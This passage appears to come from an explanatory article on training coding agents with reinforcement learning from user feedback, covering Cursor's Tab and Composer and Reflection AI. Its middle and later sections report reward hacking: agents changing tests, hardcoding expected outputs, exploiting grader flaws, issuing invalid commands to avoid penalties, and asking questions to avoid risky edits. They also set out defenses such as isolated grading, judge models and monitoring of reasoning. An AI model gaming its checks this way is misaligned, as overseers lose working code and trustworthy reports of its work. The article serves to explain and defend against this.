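Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers can release a new version and collect the data for the next update in 1.5 to 2 hours. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

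The second product, Composer, is a full coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues turn billions of tokens from user sessions into rewards and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison with real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but the agent was already a working product. An edit that stays in the code is the closest existing equivalent of a merged pull request.

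Most users respond to an edit within an hour. Cursor's developers expect future agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since users would judge a complete result. Composer 2.5's attempts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. To help with credit assignment, Cursor added written feedback about particular points in an attempt.

### When cheating is more common than success

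Training reinforces any behavior that earns the reward, including passing the tests without fixing the bug. Suppose an agent fixes a bug once in 1,000 attempts and cheats the tests successfully once in 50. Training then reinforces cheating 20 times as often as fixing the bug. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one successful cheat is 15%, compared with 0.8% for at least one real fix.

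The trick's lead over the honest fix also grows during training. If a policy has one adjustable score for each of three outcomes (honest success, trick and failure) and is trained with exact gradients, the trick gains faster than the honest fix because it is more common, even though both earn the same reward. By the time the agent cheats in half its attempts, the trick is about 130 times as common as the honest fix. When it cheats in 99% of them, the ratio is about 1,300 to 1, and honest success is slightly rarer than it was at the start. Almost every attempt now earns the full reward, so there is hardly any signal left to correct this.

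A competent agent faces much less pressure to cheat. If it fixes the bug honestly in 30% of attempts and cheats in 2%, training reinforces the honest fixes more often, and they become more common relative to cheating.

Coding agents have cheated both by fooling the tests and by exploiting the way a company collects its data. Reflection AI lists several possible tricks, including changing the tests, writing the expected outputs directly into the program and exploiting weaknesses in the grading software. Its model discovered new tricks during training, and the company had to keep updating the instructions for the model that looked for them.

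Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two loopholes in Composer's training. At first, their software discarded any example with an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing an invalid command on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers then counted invalid commands as failures. Later, the agent learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until the developers changed the reward.

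Reflection AI combined several defenses:

- It tested each patch in a separate environment, so that an agent couldn't tamper with the grading software.
- It removed later versions of the code from the project's history, where an agent might have found the official solution.
- It had another agent try to earn the reward for command-line tasks without doing the work, and dropped every task where that agent succeeded.
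- A judge model inspected the patches that passed, and any cheating it found scored the same as a failure.

The judge has to be very good when honest success is rare. In the example with 1 honest fix and 20 tricks per 1,000 attempts, it must catch about 95% of the tricks for the honest fix to gain as fast as the trick. This requirement becomes easier to meet as the agent improves. With 95% detection, a trick gets an average reward of 0.05, so its average advantage is negative once the agent's average reward rises above 0.05.

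Removing tasks that the agent never solves honestly helps for the same reason. On an impossible task, the agent can earn a reward only by cheating, and a filter based only on the pass rate would keep the task once the cheating began to work. Reflection AI therefore also removed tasks after seeing an agent cheat on them. It monitored the model's written reasoning for signs of intent to cheat, but did not use those signs directly as a training signal.
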